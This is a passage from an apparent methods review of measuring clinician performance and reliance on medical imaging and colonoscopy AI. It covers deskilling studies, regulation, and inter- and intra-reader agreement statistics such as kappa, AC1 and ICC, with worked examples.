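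A milder option is to delay the AI output until the reader has completed a provisional report, which the reader can then revise before it goes out. Patients in a screening programme lose almost nothing from the delay, but it could harm patients where the AI is used to move suspected brain haemorrhages to the top of the list. The hospital also gets a two-step record, with the drawbacks described earlier, rather than a true unaided reading.

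#### How many examinations it takes

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% significance level:

Examinations per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose readers find 6 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 7 with it. Then p₁ is 0.006 and p₂ is 0.007. The bracket is 0.0129 and the squared difference is 0.000001, so each group needs about 101,000 examinations. Detecting a rise to 8 per 1,000 would take about 27,000 per group, and a rise to 9 about 13,000.

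A department that screens 20,000 women a year would need ten years to detect the rise to 7 if it withheld the AI from half of them. If it withheld the AI from only a tenth, the number of women examined without it would fall from 101,000 to about 53,000, but the study would take 26 years. Only a large programme or a group of hospitals can answer this question.

Randomising by reader may not work, however long the trial runs. Suppose true detection rates vary between readers with a standard deviation of 1 per 1,000, roughly in line with the English figures quoted earlier. With seven readers in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of at least 0.53 per 1,000, however many women they examined. Detecting a difference of 1 per 1,000 requires a standard error of about 0.36 per 1,000. The hospital would need at least 16 readers in each group, or good records of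 how each reader performed beforehand.

A single department can still learn something about over-reliance, because false alarms are common. With 20,000 examinations a year and a 5% false-alarm rate, each half would contain about 500 false alarms a year. If readers recall 30% of those women without seeing the flag and 40% when they see it, about 350 per group are enough to detect the difference. Cancers that the AI misses are much rarer. If there are 12 a year, six fall into each half, and detecting even a drop in sensitivity from 71% to 39% would take about six years plus follow-up.

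### Unaided detection in Polish colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from four of the Polish centres in ACCEPT. During a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the bowel with a flexible camera and removes any suspicious growths. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates later develop fewer bowel cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate in examinations done without AI before and after the centres began using AI in late 2021.

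The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average. The researchers looked at examinations from roughly three months before and three months after the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction to give the doctors time to get used to it.

| | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
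|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI switched off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI switched on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination stayed the same, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

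#### Other explanations

The trial randomised AI use by day, but its main comparison is between two periods that also differed in other ways. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors or given them less time. He also doubts that such experienced doctors would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

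Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the inspection takes place. These data would have helped to test the workload explanation. Zhou also thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remain after adjustment. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

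The third row of the table is another reason for caution. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average. Here the rate with AI was lower than the unaided rate in the first period, though not significantly so. This could happen if clinicians lost unaided skill and the AI only partly made up for it. It could also happen if the second period had a busier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas, since either would lower the rates both with and without AI.

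The p value of 0.009 also makes the result look firmer than it is. The published counts show that the four centres' rates changed by −12.1, −8.4, −3.8 and −0.8 percentage points. A simple t test on those four changes gives a p value of about 0.09. The test is crude and has little power, but it better indicates how far the result might extend to other centres. The largest fall was at the centre with by far the highest starting rate, 39.7%, so some of that fall may be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

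If the effect is real, it makes other trials harder to interpret. Yuichi Mori, the senior author, told The ASCO Post, in *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, that doctors in the unaided arms of earlier trials may also have been affected by using AI. The Polish data illustrate this carry-over problem. Examinations with AI did 2.9 points better than unaided ones from the same period, a difference that chance could explain, but 3.1 points worse than those from before AI was introduced.

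#### The letters and the reply

In a letter the journal later published under the study's own title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work with the AI off. Both suggestions are sensible, but the study did not measure where the doctors' attention went, so it can't show that they redirected it to anything useful.

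Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that the detection rate had left out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths. They also cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

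### Studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

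| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% came mostly from a change in which doctors did the examinations, because three doctors with low rates did only 56 between them in the last phase. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the last phase as in the first (odds ratio 1.03).

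How reassuring this is depends on the study's power. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each experience group, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. By the formula above, 80% power requires about 1,370 examinations per phase, so the plan reached it only for the two groups combined, with about 50% power for each group alone. They later recruited more patients. The experienced doctors did over 1,000 examinations in each phase, so a fall of 6 points in their group would probably have been detected. The 95% confidence interval for their change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. This interval ignores differences between doctors in how much they changed.

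The Norwegian researchers suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would reflect effort or habit more than lost skill.

A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed AI in half the examination rooms of one hospital for three years, so their doctors also worked both with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline, but over three years doctors had time to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), noted that doctors had found more than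 twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It proposed that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but doctors rarely miss invasive cancers at such a rate, and the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random. A difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation as distraction.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent, which seems fair. It is too early to tell hospitals whether AI erodes skill within three months. Neither result applies directly to radiology, because detection in colonoscopy also depends on how well the doctor moves the camera. A programme that wants to know about its own readers should measure their unaided performance before it installs AI, because it can't get that baseline later. It should then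 keep measuring unaided performance in the same way, on randomly withheld cases or scheduled tests, and track workload and case mix, though finding the cause of any change would take further work.

### What hospitals have to measure

In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved guidance on imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The guidance is advisory and does not set a legal standard of care. In its summary, the College tells hospitals to monitor the AI, checking "real-world model performance for drift and safety issues", and to "define stop rules".

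The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the fuller text that went to the vote, comes closer to measuring readers. It recommends continuous monitoring of the AI's accuracy, calibration and drift, and defines drift as a decline in the model. It also recommends that practices log, in a standard form, when readers accept, reject or override AI output. A hospital could use this log to study reliance if it later added the correct answer for each case. In the text's example for children's imaging, a persistently high override rate is a possible reason to take the AI offline, but the text has no corresponding rule for an override rate that falls to almost zero.

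The same text says that a qualified user must be able to provide the service without the AI, and that practices should plan for outages. It does not call for checks on whether users can still work without the AI after years of using it.

The EU's AI Act mentions over-reliance by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system's operation. Neither article requires a hospital to measure how often its readers follow wrong output. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December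 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its questions covered how the software performs and how clinicians interact with the devices, but a request for comment does not require hospitals to do anything.

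## Measuring agreement within and between readers

Measuring agreement doesn't require a reference standard, so a hospital can do it as soon as two people have read the same cases or one person has read them twice. But readers also agree when they make the same mistake, and AI gives them a common source of mistakes.

The formulas are the same for inter-reader and intra-reader agreement. For one reader, the first and second readings take the place of the two readers. The choice of coefficient depends mainly on what kind of answer the reader records. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, compare the available methods, of which these are the most useful here:

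| Answer | Example | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, two readings | Recall or no recall | Percent agreement, positive and negative agreement, Cohen's kappa |
| Ordered category, two readings | BI-RADS 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa |
| Category, three or more readers | Type of abnormality | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Measurement | Diameter of a lung nodule | Intraclass correlation, Bland-Altman limits |

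### Yes/no answers

Suppose two readers judge the same n cases. Both call a of them abnormal, only the first reader calls b abnormal, only the second calls c abnormal, and both call d normal. Three simple measures follow:

Percent agreement = (a + d) ÷ n

Positive agreement = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

Negative agreement = 2d ÷ (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement is the share of all "abnormal" calls, by either reader, that the other reader matched. Negative agreement is the same for "normal" calls. None of the three measures corrects for agreement by chance. Two readers who each recalled 5% of women at random would still agree on about 90% of all the women.

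Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases that the first and second readers call abnormal. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the readers agree no more often than they would if they called cases abnormal independently at those rates.

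### When most cases are normal

The trouble with kappa begins when one answer is much more common than the other. In both of these invented sets of 100 cases, the readers agree on 90:

| | Half the cases look abnormal | Few cases look abnormal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both say abnormal | 45 | 2 |
| Only reader 1 says abnormal | 5 | 5 |
| Only reader 2 says abnormal | 5 | 5 |
| Both say normal | 45 | 88 |
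| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Positive agreement | 90% | 29% |
| Negative agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the second set, each reader calls 7% of cases abnormal, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.07² + 0.93², or 87%. The readers' actual agreement of 90% is only slightly higher, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

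The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. It uses the kappa formula but replaces expected agreement with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of p₁ and p₂. In the second set this is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or 13%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

Gwet reasons that readers are certain about some cases and guess at random on the rest, so only the guessed cases can produce agreement by chance. Nobody can observe how many cases are guessed, so he estimates the number from how evenly the answers divide. He treats a near 50:50 split as a possible sign of guessing.

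*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 study of psychiatric diagnosis that Gwet co-wrote, argues for AC1 on practical grounds. Four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of one personality disorder, yet three of the four kappas were between 0.57 and 0.74. The corresponding AC1 values were 0.76 to 0.84, closer to what a clinician would expect from such agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) recommends AC1 or a similar statistic whenever one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases, which would include all screening.

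Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is actually the rate at which two unrelated readers would *disagree*. That rate falls as one answer becomes more common, whereas chance agreement rises. AC1 therefore rises when high agreement is easiest to achieve. In one of their examples, adapted here to imaging, two readers each call ten of 100 cases abnormal and never pick the same one. They agree on 80 cases, the fewest possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

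Vach and Gerke have the stronger argument, at least for screening. When disease is rare, most answers are "normal" whether or not the readers are guessing about the difficult cases, so a large majority of "normal" answers is poor evidence that they aren't guessing. Two readers who each called 7% of cases abnormal, but whose answers were unrelated, would have an AC1 of 0.85, so the 0.89 in the table is much less impressive than it looks. The kappa of 0.23 reflects real disagreement, since the readers agreed on only two of the 12 cases that either called abnormal.

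Still, kappa describes a pair of readers on a particular set of cases, and people often treat it as a property of the readers alone. It can also hide the kind of disagreement. If the four cells were 2, 10, 0 and 88 instead of 2, 5, 5 and 88, percent agreement and positive agreement would be unchanged, and kappa would be 0.26 instead of 0.23. But one reader would be recalling everyone the other recalled, plus ten more women. These readers have different operating points, which a department might address by discussing thresholds. It would need a different discussion with readers who each recall five women the other does not.

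It is sensible to publish all four cells of the two-by-two table so that anyone can calculate the coefficient they prefer. Positive agreement is usually more informative about a screening programme than kappa or AC1. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more indicators, which ought to point in the same direction. When findings are rare, kappa and AC1 may well point in opposite directions, and the four cells are needed to see why.

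### Ordered categories

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between BI-RADS 1 and 5 the same as one between 4 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ expected weighted disagreement)

With linear weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to the number of steps between the categories. With quadratic weights, it counts in proportion to the square of that number, so the four steps from 1 to 5 count 16 times as much as a single step. The choice matters. Suppose two readers sort 100 cases into three categories:

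| | Reader 2: benign | Reader 2: uncertain | Reader 2: suspicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reader 1: benign | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Reader 1: uncertain | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Reader 1: suspicious | 2 | 4 | 14 |

The readings differ by one step 24 times and by two steps four times. With linear weights, these disagreements add up to 24 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 32. Unrelated readers with the same totals would produce 32 one-step and 24 two-step disagreements, which add up to 80. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 32/80, or 0.60. Ordinary kappa is 0.50. Quadratic weights give 0.69, so a "weighted kappa" is hard to interpret unless the report names the weights.

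Both sets of weights treat all steps of the same length as equal, but in BI-RADS, moving from 1 to 2 changes nothing for the patient, while moving from 3 to 4 usually leads to a biopsy. It therefore helps to also report yes/no agreement at the threshold for action. Weighted kappa also doesn't show whether one reader tends to choose higher categories than the other. The Svensson method, which Geijer and colleagues describe, shows this for two readings by reporting the systematic shift separately from the random scatter.

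### More than two readers

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a group. For each case, it uses the share of reader pairs who gave the same answer. If four of five readers call a case abnormal and one calls it normal, six of the ten possible pairs agree, or 60%. Then:

Fleiss' kappa = (average share of agreeing pairs − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

The expected share is the sum of the squares of each answer's proportion of all readings. If 30% of answers are "abnormal" and the rest are "normal", it is 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. The coefficient has the same prevalence problem as Cohen's kappa. It also ignores the order of categories and requires the same number of readings for every case. It can't distinguish one reader who often disagrees with the rest from a group in which everybody disagrees a little, so a department should also look at the results for each pair of readers.

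In daily work, some readers will miss some cases. Krippendorff's alpha can handle these gaps, and it works with yes/no answers, ordered categories and measurements:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The analyst defines disagreement to suit the scale, much as with the weights above. Like the kappas, alpha combines systematic and random differences between readers.

### Measurements

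For sizes, volumes or suspicion scores from 0 to 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of all the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between cases. A common version is:

ICC = case variance ÷ (case variance + reader variance + residual variance)

Suppose several readers measure lung nodules whose true diameters have a variance of 25 mm². Systematic differences between readers have a variance of 1 mm², and the residual variance is 2 mm². The ICC is 25/28, or 0.89. If the same readers measured nodules of more similar size, with a variance of 4 mm², the ICC would fall to 4/7, or 0.57, even though their measurements would be just as precise. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the cases vary.

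The ICC has several versions, and researchers don't always report which one they used. The ICC for consistency, here 0.93, leaves out the reader variance, so it ignores that one reader always measures larger than another. Using the average of three readers' measurements gives 0.96, which is misleading if a single reader will measure each nodule in practice. Geijer and colleagues say the ICC is unsuitable for small datasets and cite a suggested minimum of three readers and 30 varied cases.

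Bland-Altman limits show the disagreement between two readers in the original units:

Limits = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If one reader measures nodules 1 mm larger than another on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 mm, the limits of agreement are −2.9 mm and 4.9 mm. About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits if the differences are roughly normally distributed. A clinician can judge from the limits whether the readers agree closely enough to detect growth between two scans, which is hard to judge from an ICC of 0.89. The limits assume that the differences are similar for small and large nodules, so one should also plot each difference against the average of the two measurements. Geijer and colleagues recommend using the plot only for description, not for drawing conclusions about readers in general.

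An ordinary correlation coefficient can't replace either method, because it would be a perfect 1 even if one reader's measurements were always 5 mm larger than another's.

### Why verbal labels don't carry over

Many papers label kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, 0.01–0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". The same readers can get very different labels in different settings.

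Take two readers who each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, as in the first example of a reader's accuracy, and suppose their errors are independent:

| | Test set, 50% cancers | Screening, 0.6% cancers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Percent agreement | 81% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| AC1 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The readers' agreement is "substantial" in the test and "slight" in the clinic when measured by kappa. If the same labels were applied to AC1, it would be "substantial" in the test and "almost perfect" in the clinic. The readers' skill and the overlap in their errors are the same in both settings.

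Vach and Gerke argue against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1 because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, but researchers still do so. For example, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a 2024 study of scans for infected hip and knee replacements, calls a value of 0.80 or more "excellent" for both AC1 and kappa.

Published values from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon*, a study of contrast-enhanced mammography, reports a kappa of 0.60 for one category of breast density and 0.50 for architectural distortion, compared with 0.25 and 0.28 in earlier mammography studies. The researchers suggest that readers have become more familiar with BI-RADS and that images have improved. Both explanations are plausible, but a different mix of cases could produce such a gap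 without any improvement. A hospital can reasonably compare its readers' kappa with and without AI on the same cases, but it shouldn't compare its own kappa with one from a journal.

### How AI can raise agreement and lower accuracy

Suppose a test set includes ten cancers that the AI missed, and two readers judge them with and without its output:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found by both readers | 5 | 4 |
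| Found by only one reader | 4 | 0 |
| Found by neither | 1 | 6 |
| Agreement | 60% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of each reader | 70% | 40% |
| Found by at least one reader | 9 | 4 |

Without AI, two readers each find seven of ten cancers, five of which both find. With AI, both overlook the same areas and find the same four cancers. Kappa for the ten cancers rises from 0.05 to 1, its maximum, while the number of cancers both readers miss rises from one to six.

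On other cases, the same rise in agreement can accompany better detection, so agreement alone doesn't show whether detection improved. If the AI had marked ten equally difficult cancers and both readers had then found the same nine, agreement would also have risen from 60% to 100%, but sensitivity would have risen from 70% to 90%.

Combining all the cases makes the problem worse, because the AI is usually right. Suppose the set contains 190 other cases, and the number with agreement rises from 171 to 181. Overall agreement then rises from 88.5% to 95.5%, which looks like a success.

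Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, always alongside accuracy. They can use the same four groups as for inserted cases (marked cancers, missed cancers, false alarms, and normal cases rated normal). For each group, with and without AI, they can count the cases that both readers, one reader or neither called abnormal. These counts give agreement, accuracy and the number of shared errors. They can also be reported when both readers call every case in a group abnormal, which leaves kappa undefined.

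Cîrlig and colleagues show how AI can shift readers' assessments in the same direction. When their ten residents reread mammograms on which the software had found nothing, they lowered the BI-RADS category 67 times and raised it 12 times. When the software reported high suspicion, they raised it 63 times and lowered it 3 times. Of all 216 changes, 131 moved the resident closer to the experts' category and 80 moved the resident further away. Changes towards the software's assessment will tend to increase agreement between readers whether or not the software is right.

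In that study, "positive agreement" is the share of breasts the experts considered suspicious that the residents also considered suspicious. It therefore measures the residents' sensitivity, with the experts as the reference standard, rather than agreement between residents. It rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

### What double reading loses

Double reading depends on the two readers missing different cancers. If they have the same sensitivity, s, and we calculate kappa on cancers alone, then:

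Share of cancers missed by both = (1 − s)² + kappa × s × (1 − s)

The first term is what independent readers would miss, and the second is the addition from shared errors. Suppose AI improves each reader but makes their errors more alike:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity of each reader | 80% | 85% |
| Kappa on cancers | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Missed by both | 8.0% | 11.8% |
| Found by at least one | 92.0% | 88.2% |

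Although each reader has improved, the two together find fewer cancers. With a sensitivity of 85%, this happens once kappa exceeds about 0.45. A study that tested readers one at a time would report only the improvement. The calculation assumes that the programme recalls every woman either reader flags. In practice, a consensus panel will dismiss some of these women, including a few with cancer.

*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for part of this comparison. Twenty-six Italian radiologists read 150 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, first without AI and at least 15 days later with it. The researchers simulated double reading by combining the unaided answers of each of the 325 possible pairs of radiologists, and by combining each radiologist's unaided answers with the AI's. They counted a case as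 positive if either member of the pair did.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| One radiologist without AI | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| One radiologist with AI | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two radiologists without AI | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| One radiologist without AI, plus the AI as independent reader | 91.8% | 83.0% |

If the radiologists' misses had been independent, two of them together would have found about 90% of the cancers. Without AI, they found 87.4%, which is close to that, so they mostly missed different cancers.

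The study did not pair two radiologists who had both seen the AI output, as happens when a double-reading programme installs the software for everyone. The formula gives a rough estimate for such a pair. Two aided readers, each with a sensitivity of 84.5%, would find fewer cancers than the two unaided readers if the aided readers' kappa on cancers exceeded about 0.78, and fewer than one unaided reader plus the independent AI if it exceeded about 0.44.

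The lower of those limits gives some reason for concern. With AI, the radiologists became more alike in how many cancers they found. The standard deviation of their sensitivities fell from 15.6 to 8.1 percentage points, and their average ended up close to the AI's own 83.3%. Similar totals don't prove that they missed the same cancers, though, and some of the convergence may be due to regression to the mean or practice, since the aided reading always came second.

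Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that AI compares well with individual radiologists but can't match the multi-reader systems that Australia, Sweden and the UK use. This is another reason to value independent errors.

Shared errors have one benefit, which is that when two readers raise the same false alarms instead of different ones, the programme sends fewer healthy women to consensus or recall. A fall in disagreements after a hospital introduces AI may therefore be harmless or even welcome, and it saves time at the consensus conference.

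A double-reading programme can look for harmful agreement by using its existing records to calculate the share of detected cancers that only one of the two readers flagged. In the invented example, this share is 26% without AI and 7% with it. If each reader had improved to detecting 85% of cancers but kappa had stayed at 0.25, the share would have fallen only to 20%. A steep fall is therefore a reason to check the cancers that surface after a normal report. A programme that wants to protect independence from the start can show the AI output to only one reader, or keep it from both until they have decided, as in the GEMINI study.

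### Studies with and without AI

Three studies have measured inter-reader agreement before and after readers had AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 readers in Singapore judged 500 mammograms, half with cancer, first without AI and a month later with it. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, a 2026 study, tested five clinicians on children's hip X-rays. *AI in diagnostic mammography matches radiologist accuracy* summarises a study in which radiologists reassessed examinations they had already read.

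| | Kappa without AI | Kappa with AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Singapore, three experience groups | 0.54, 0.59, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.71 | Residents' sensitivity rose by 5 to 9 points, consultants' by 2 |
| Children's hip fractures | 0.49 | 0.61 | Mean AUC of the three junior readers rose from 0.735 to 0.818 |
| Diagnostic mammography | 0.458 | 0.46 | Sensitivity stayed at 90%, specificity rose from 92% to 93% |

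None of the three increases in Singapore was statistically significant, despite the statement in the study's summary that AI improved agreement. The increases are also about what one would expect from better accuracy alone. If readers' errors were independent, the gains in sensitivity and specificity would have raised kappa by roughly 0.04 to 0.09, and the actual increases were 0.03 to 0.06. The calculation is crude because the errors were not independent, but it gives no sign that the readers had begun to share the AI's mistakes.

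The hip fracture result also looks favorable because agreement and accuracy rose together. Agreement went from 0.49 to 0.61, or from "moderate" to "substantial" on the labels above, though the numbers are more informative than the labels. There were only five readers, and much of the increase could have come from the three junior readers catching up with the two senior radiologists. The diagnostic mammography study offers little evidence of benefit or harm, because neither agreement nor accuracy changed much.

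All these kappas cover the whole set of cases, so they could hide an increase in shared errors on the cases the AI got wrong.

Changes have been larger in breast density assessment, where readers choose among four categories and often disagree about borderline cases. Ahmadzade and colleagues found that general radiologists' kappa against a reference standard rose from 0.50 to 0.81 with AI. This kappa measures accuracy more than consistency, and it depends on how the researchers set the standard. In *AI-assisted Decision-support Framework for Breast Density and Background Parenchymal Enhancement Assessment*, a 2026 study of contrast-enhanced mammography, disagreement in borderline categories was 22% lower with AI, a result the researchers call exploratory. Consistent density readings may be useful in themselves, because hospitals that use the same thresholds can at least compare their patients,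 but consistency in cancer detection has no such value when readers miss the same cancers.

There is less evidence about intra-reader agreement, but Ahmadzade and colleagues report that it improved with AI. *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* (2023) has a design worth copying. Seven radiologists read 100 pairs of images twice without AI and twice with it, and the researchers calculated each radiologist's linear weighted kappa in each condition, then averaged the results.

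Even with that design, higher intra-reader agreement may come from the software. A fixed version of an AI product normally gives the same output for the same image, so a reader who copied the output every time would have an intra-reader kappa of 1. A department that measures intra-reader agreement on AI-assisted reads should include repeat cases on which the output is wrong, and count how often the reader gives the same wrong answer twice.

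## Testing whether agreement has changed over time

Kappa will vary from year to year even if a department's readers stay the same. Some of the variation is chance, which a statistical test can allow for. Some comes from differences in the cases, which are better controlled in the study design than corrected for afterwards. For example, the two readers of fixed skill in the last section had a kappa of 0.61 on a test set that was half cancers and 0.11 in screening.

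Other differences between patients can matter as much as prevalence. Vanbelle (2009), in *Agreement between raters and groups of raters*, compared a new test for blood clots with the standard one in 50 patients. Kappa was 0.76 in the 23 patients older than 73.5 and 0.08 in the 27 younger ones. The groups are tiny, but if a department's patients became younger, a kappa like this could fall sharply without any change in the readers.

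### Choosing the cases

The most reliable plan is to give readers the same cases with the same AI output in each period, so that differences between cases can't explain a change in agreement. Drug trials that judge a treatment by its effect on scans often use a version of this. Central readers who don't know which treatment each patient received read the scans, then reread some of them later to check that their standards haven't changed. This suits a trial that lasts a few years, but a hospital that kept the same set for ten years would be testing its readers on images from an old machine and output from software it had since replaced.

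Fresh random samples avoid that problem, and readers can't remember the cases. But the samples need to match in the share of diseased cases, the types of finding and the difficulty, and the match will never be exact. Fresh samples also give a less precise estimate of the change, because differences between cases no longer cancel out. In the worked example below, a department would need almost twice as many cases in each period to measure the change as precisely.

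Routine cases are plentiful and take readers no extra time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) uses routine CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. Radiologists reported an embolism in 84.1% of the scans that the AI flagged, and none in 97.2% of those it did not flag. A department could track these two percentages every month. However, the first would fall if more patients had small, doubtful clots, so the analysis would have to adjust for the patients' characteristics and who read the scan. The middle half of the 389 radiologists reported embolism in 4.35% to 12.5% of their scans, although much of that range may come from radiologists who read only a few.

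Adjustment can account only for differences the hospital has recorded. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months, with AI visible for two months and hidden for two. They took 13.3 seconds per examination with AI and 14.8 without. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, median reading time instead rose from 14 to 19 seconds after a group of screening centres introduced AI, and the increase remained after adjustment for the radiologist and the type of finding. Both results may be correct for the places studied, but neither study can separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that differed between the periods.

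A sensible compromise is to keep a permanent block of repeat cases and add fresh ones each year. If agreement falls on both sets, the readers have probably changed, but if it falls only on the fresh cases, those cases were probably harder.

### Memory and workload

Memory is a bigger problem for measuring agreement than for measuring accuracy. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 chest X-rays with and without AI, with no set gap between readings. AI was equally likely to come first or second, so memory should have helped both conditions equally. Balancing the order this way would not solve the problem in a study of repeatability, because a reader who remembers an earlier answer is likely to repeat it whichever reading came first.

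The gap between a reader's two readings of a case should be the same in every period. If a reader repeats cases after one month in the first year and after six months in the second, kappa may fall only because they remember fewer of the cases. A gap of several months seems safer than the two weeks some studies allow.

To test whether two colleagues agree less than they did, each must read every case once in each period. To test whether one reader has become less consistent, that reader must read every case twice in each period, or four times in all. With 60 cases, a department would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in kappa only if the fall were about 0.28 or more. Having the same chance of detecting a fall of 0.15 would take about 210 cases, or 840 readings for a test of one reader's consistency. Both estimates assume that half the cases look abnormal, kappa is about 0.7, and the same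 cases are used in both periods.

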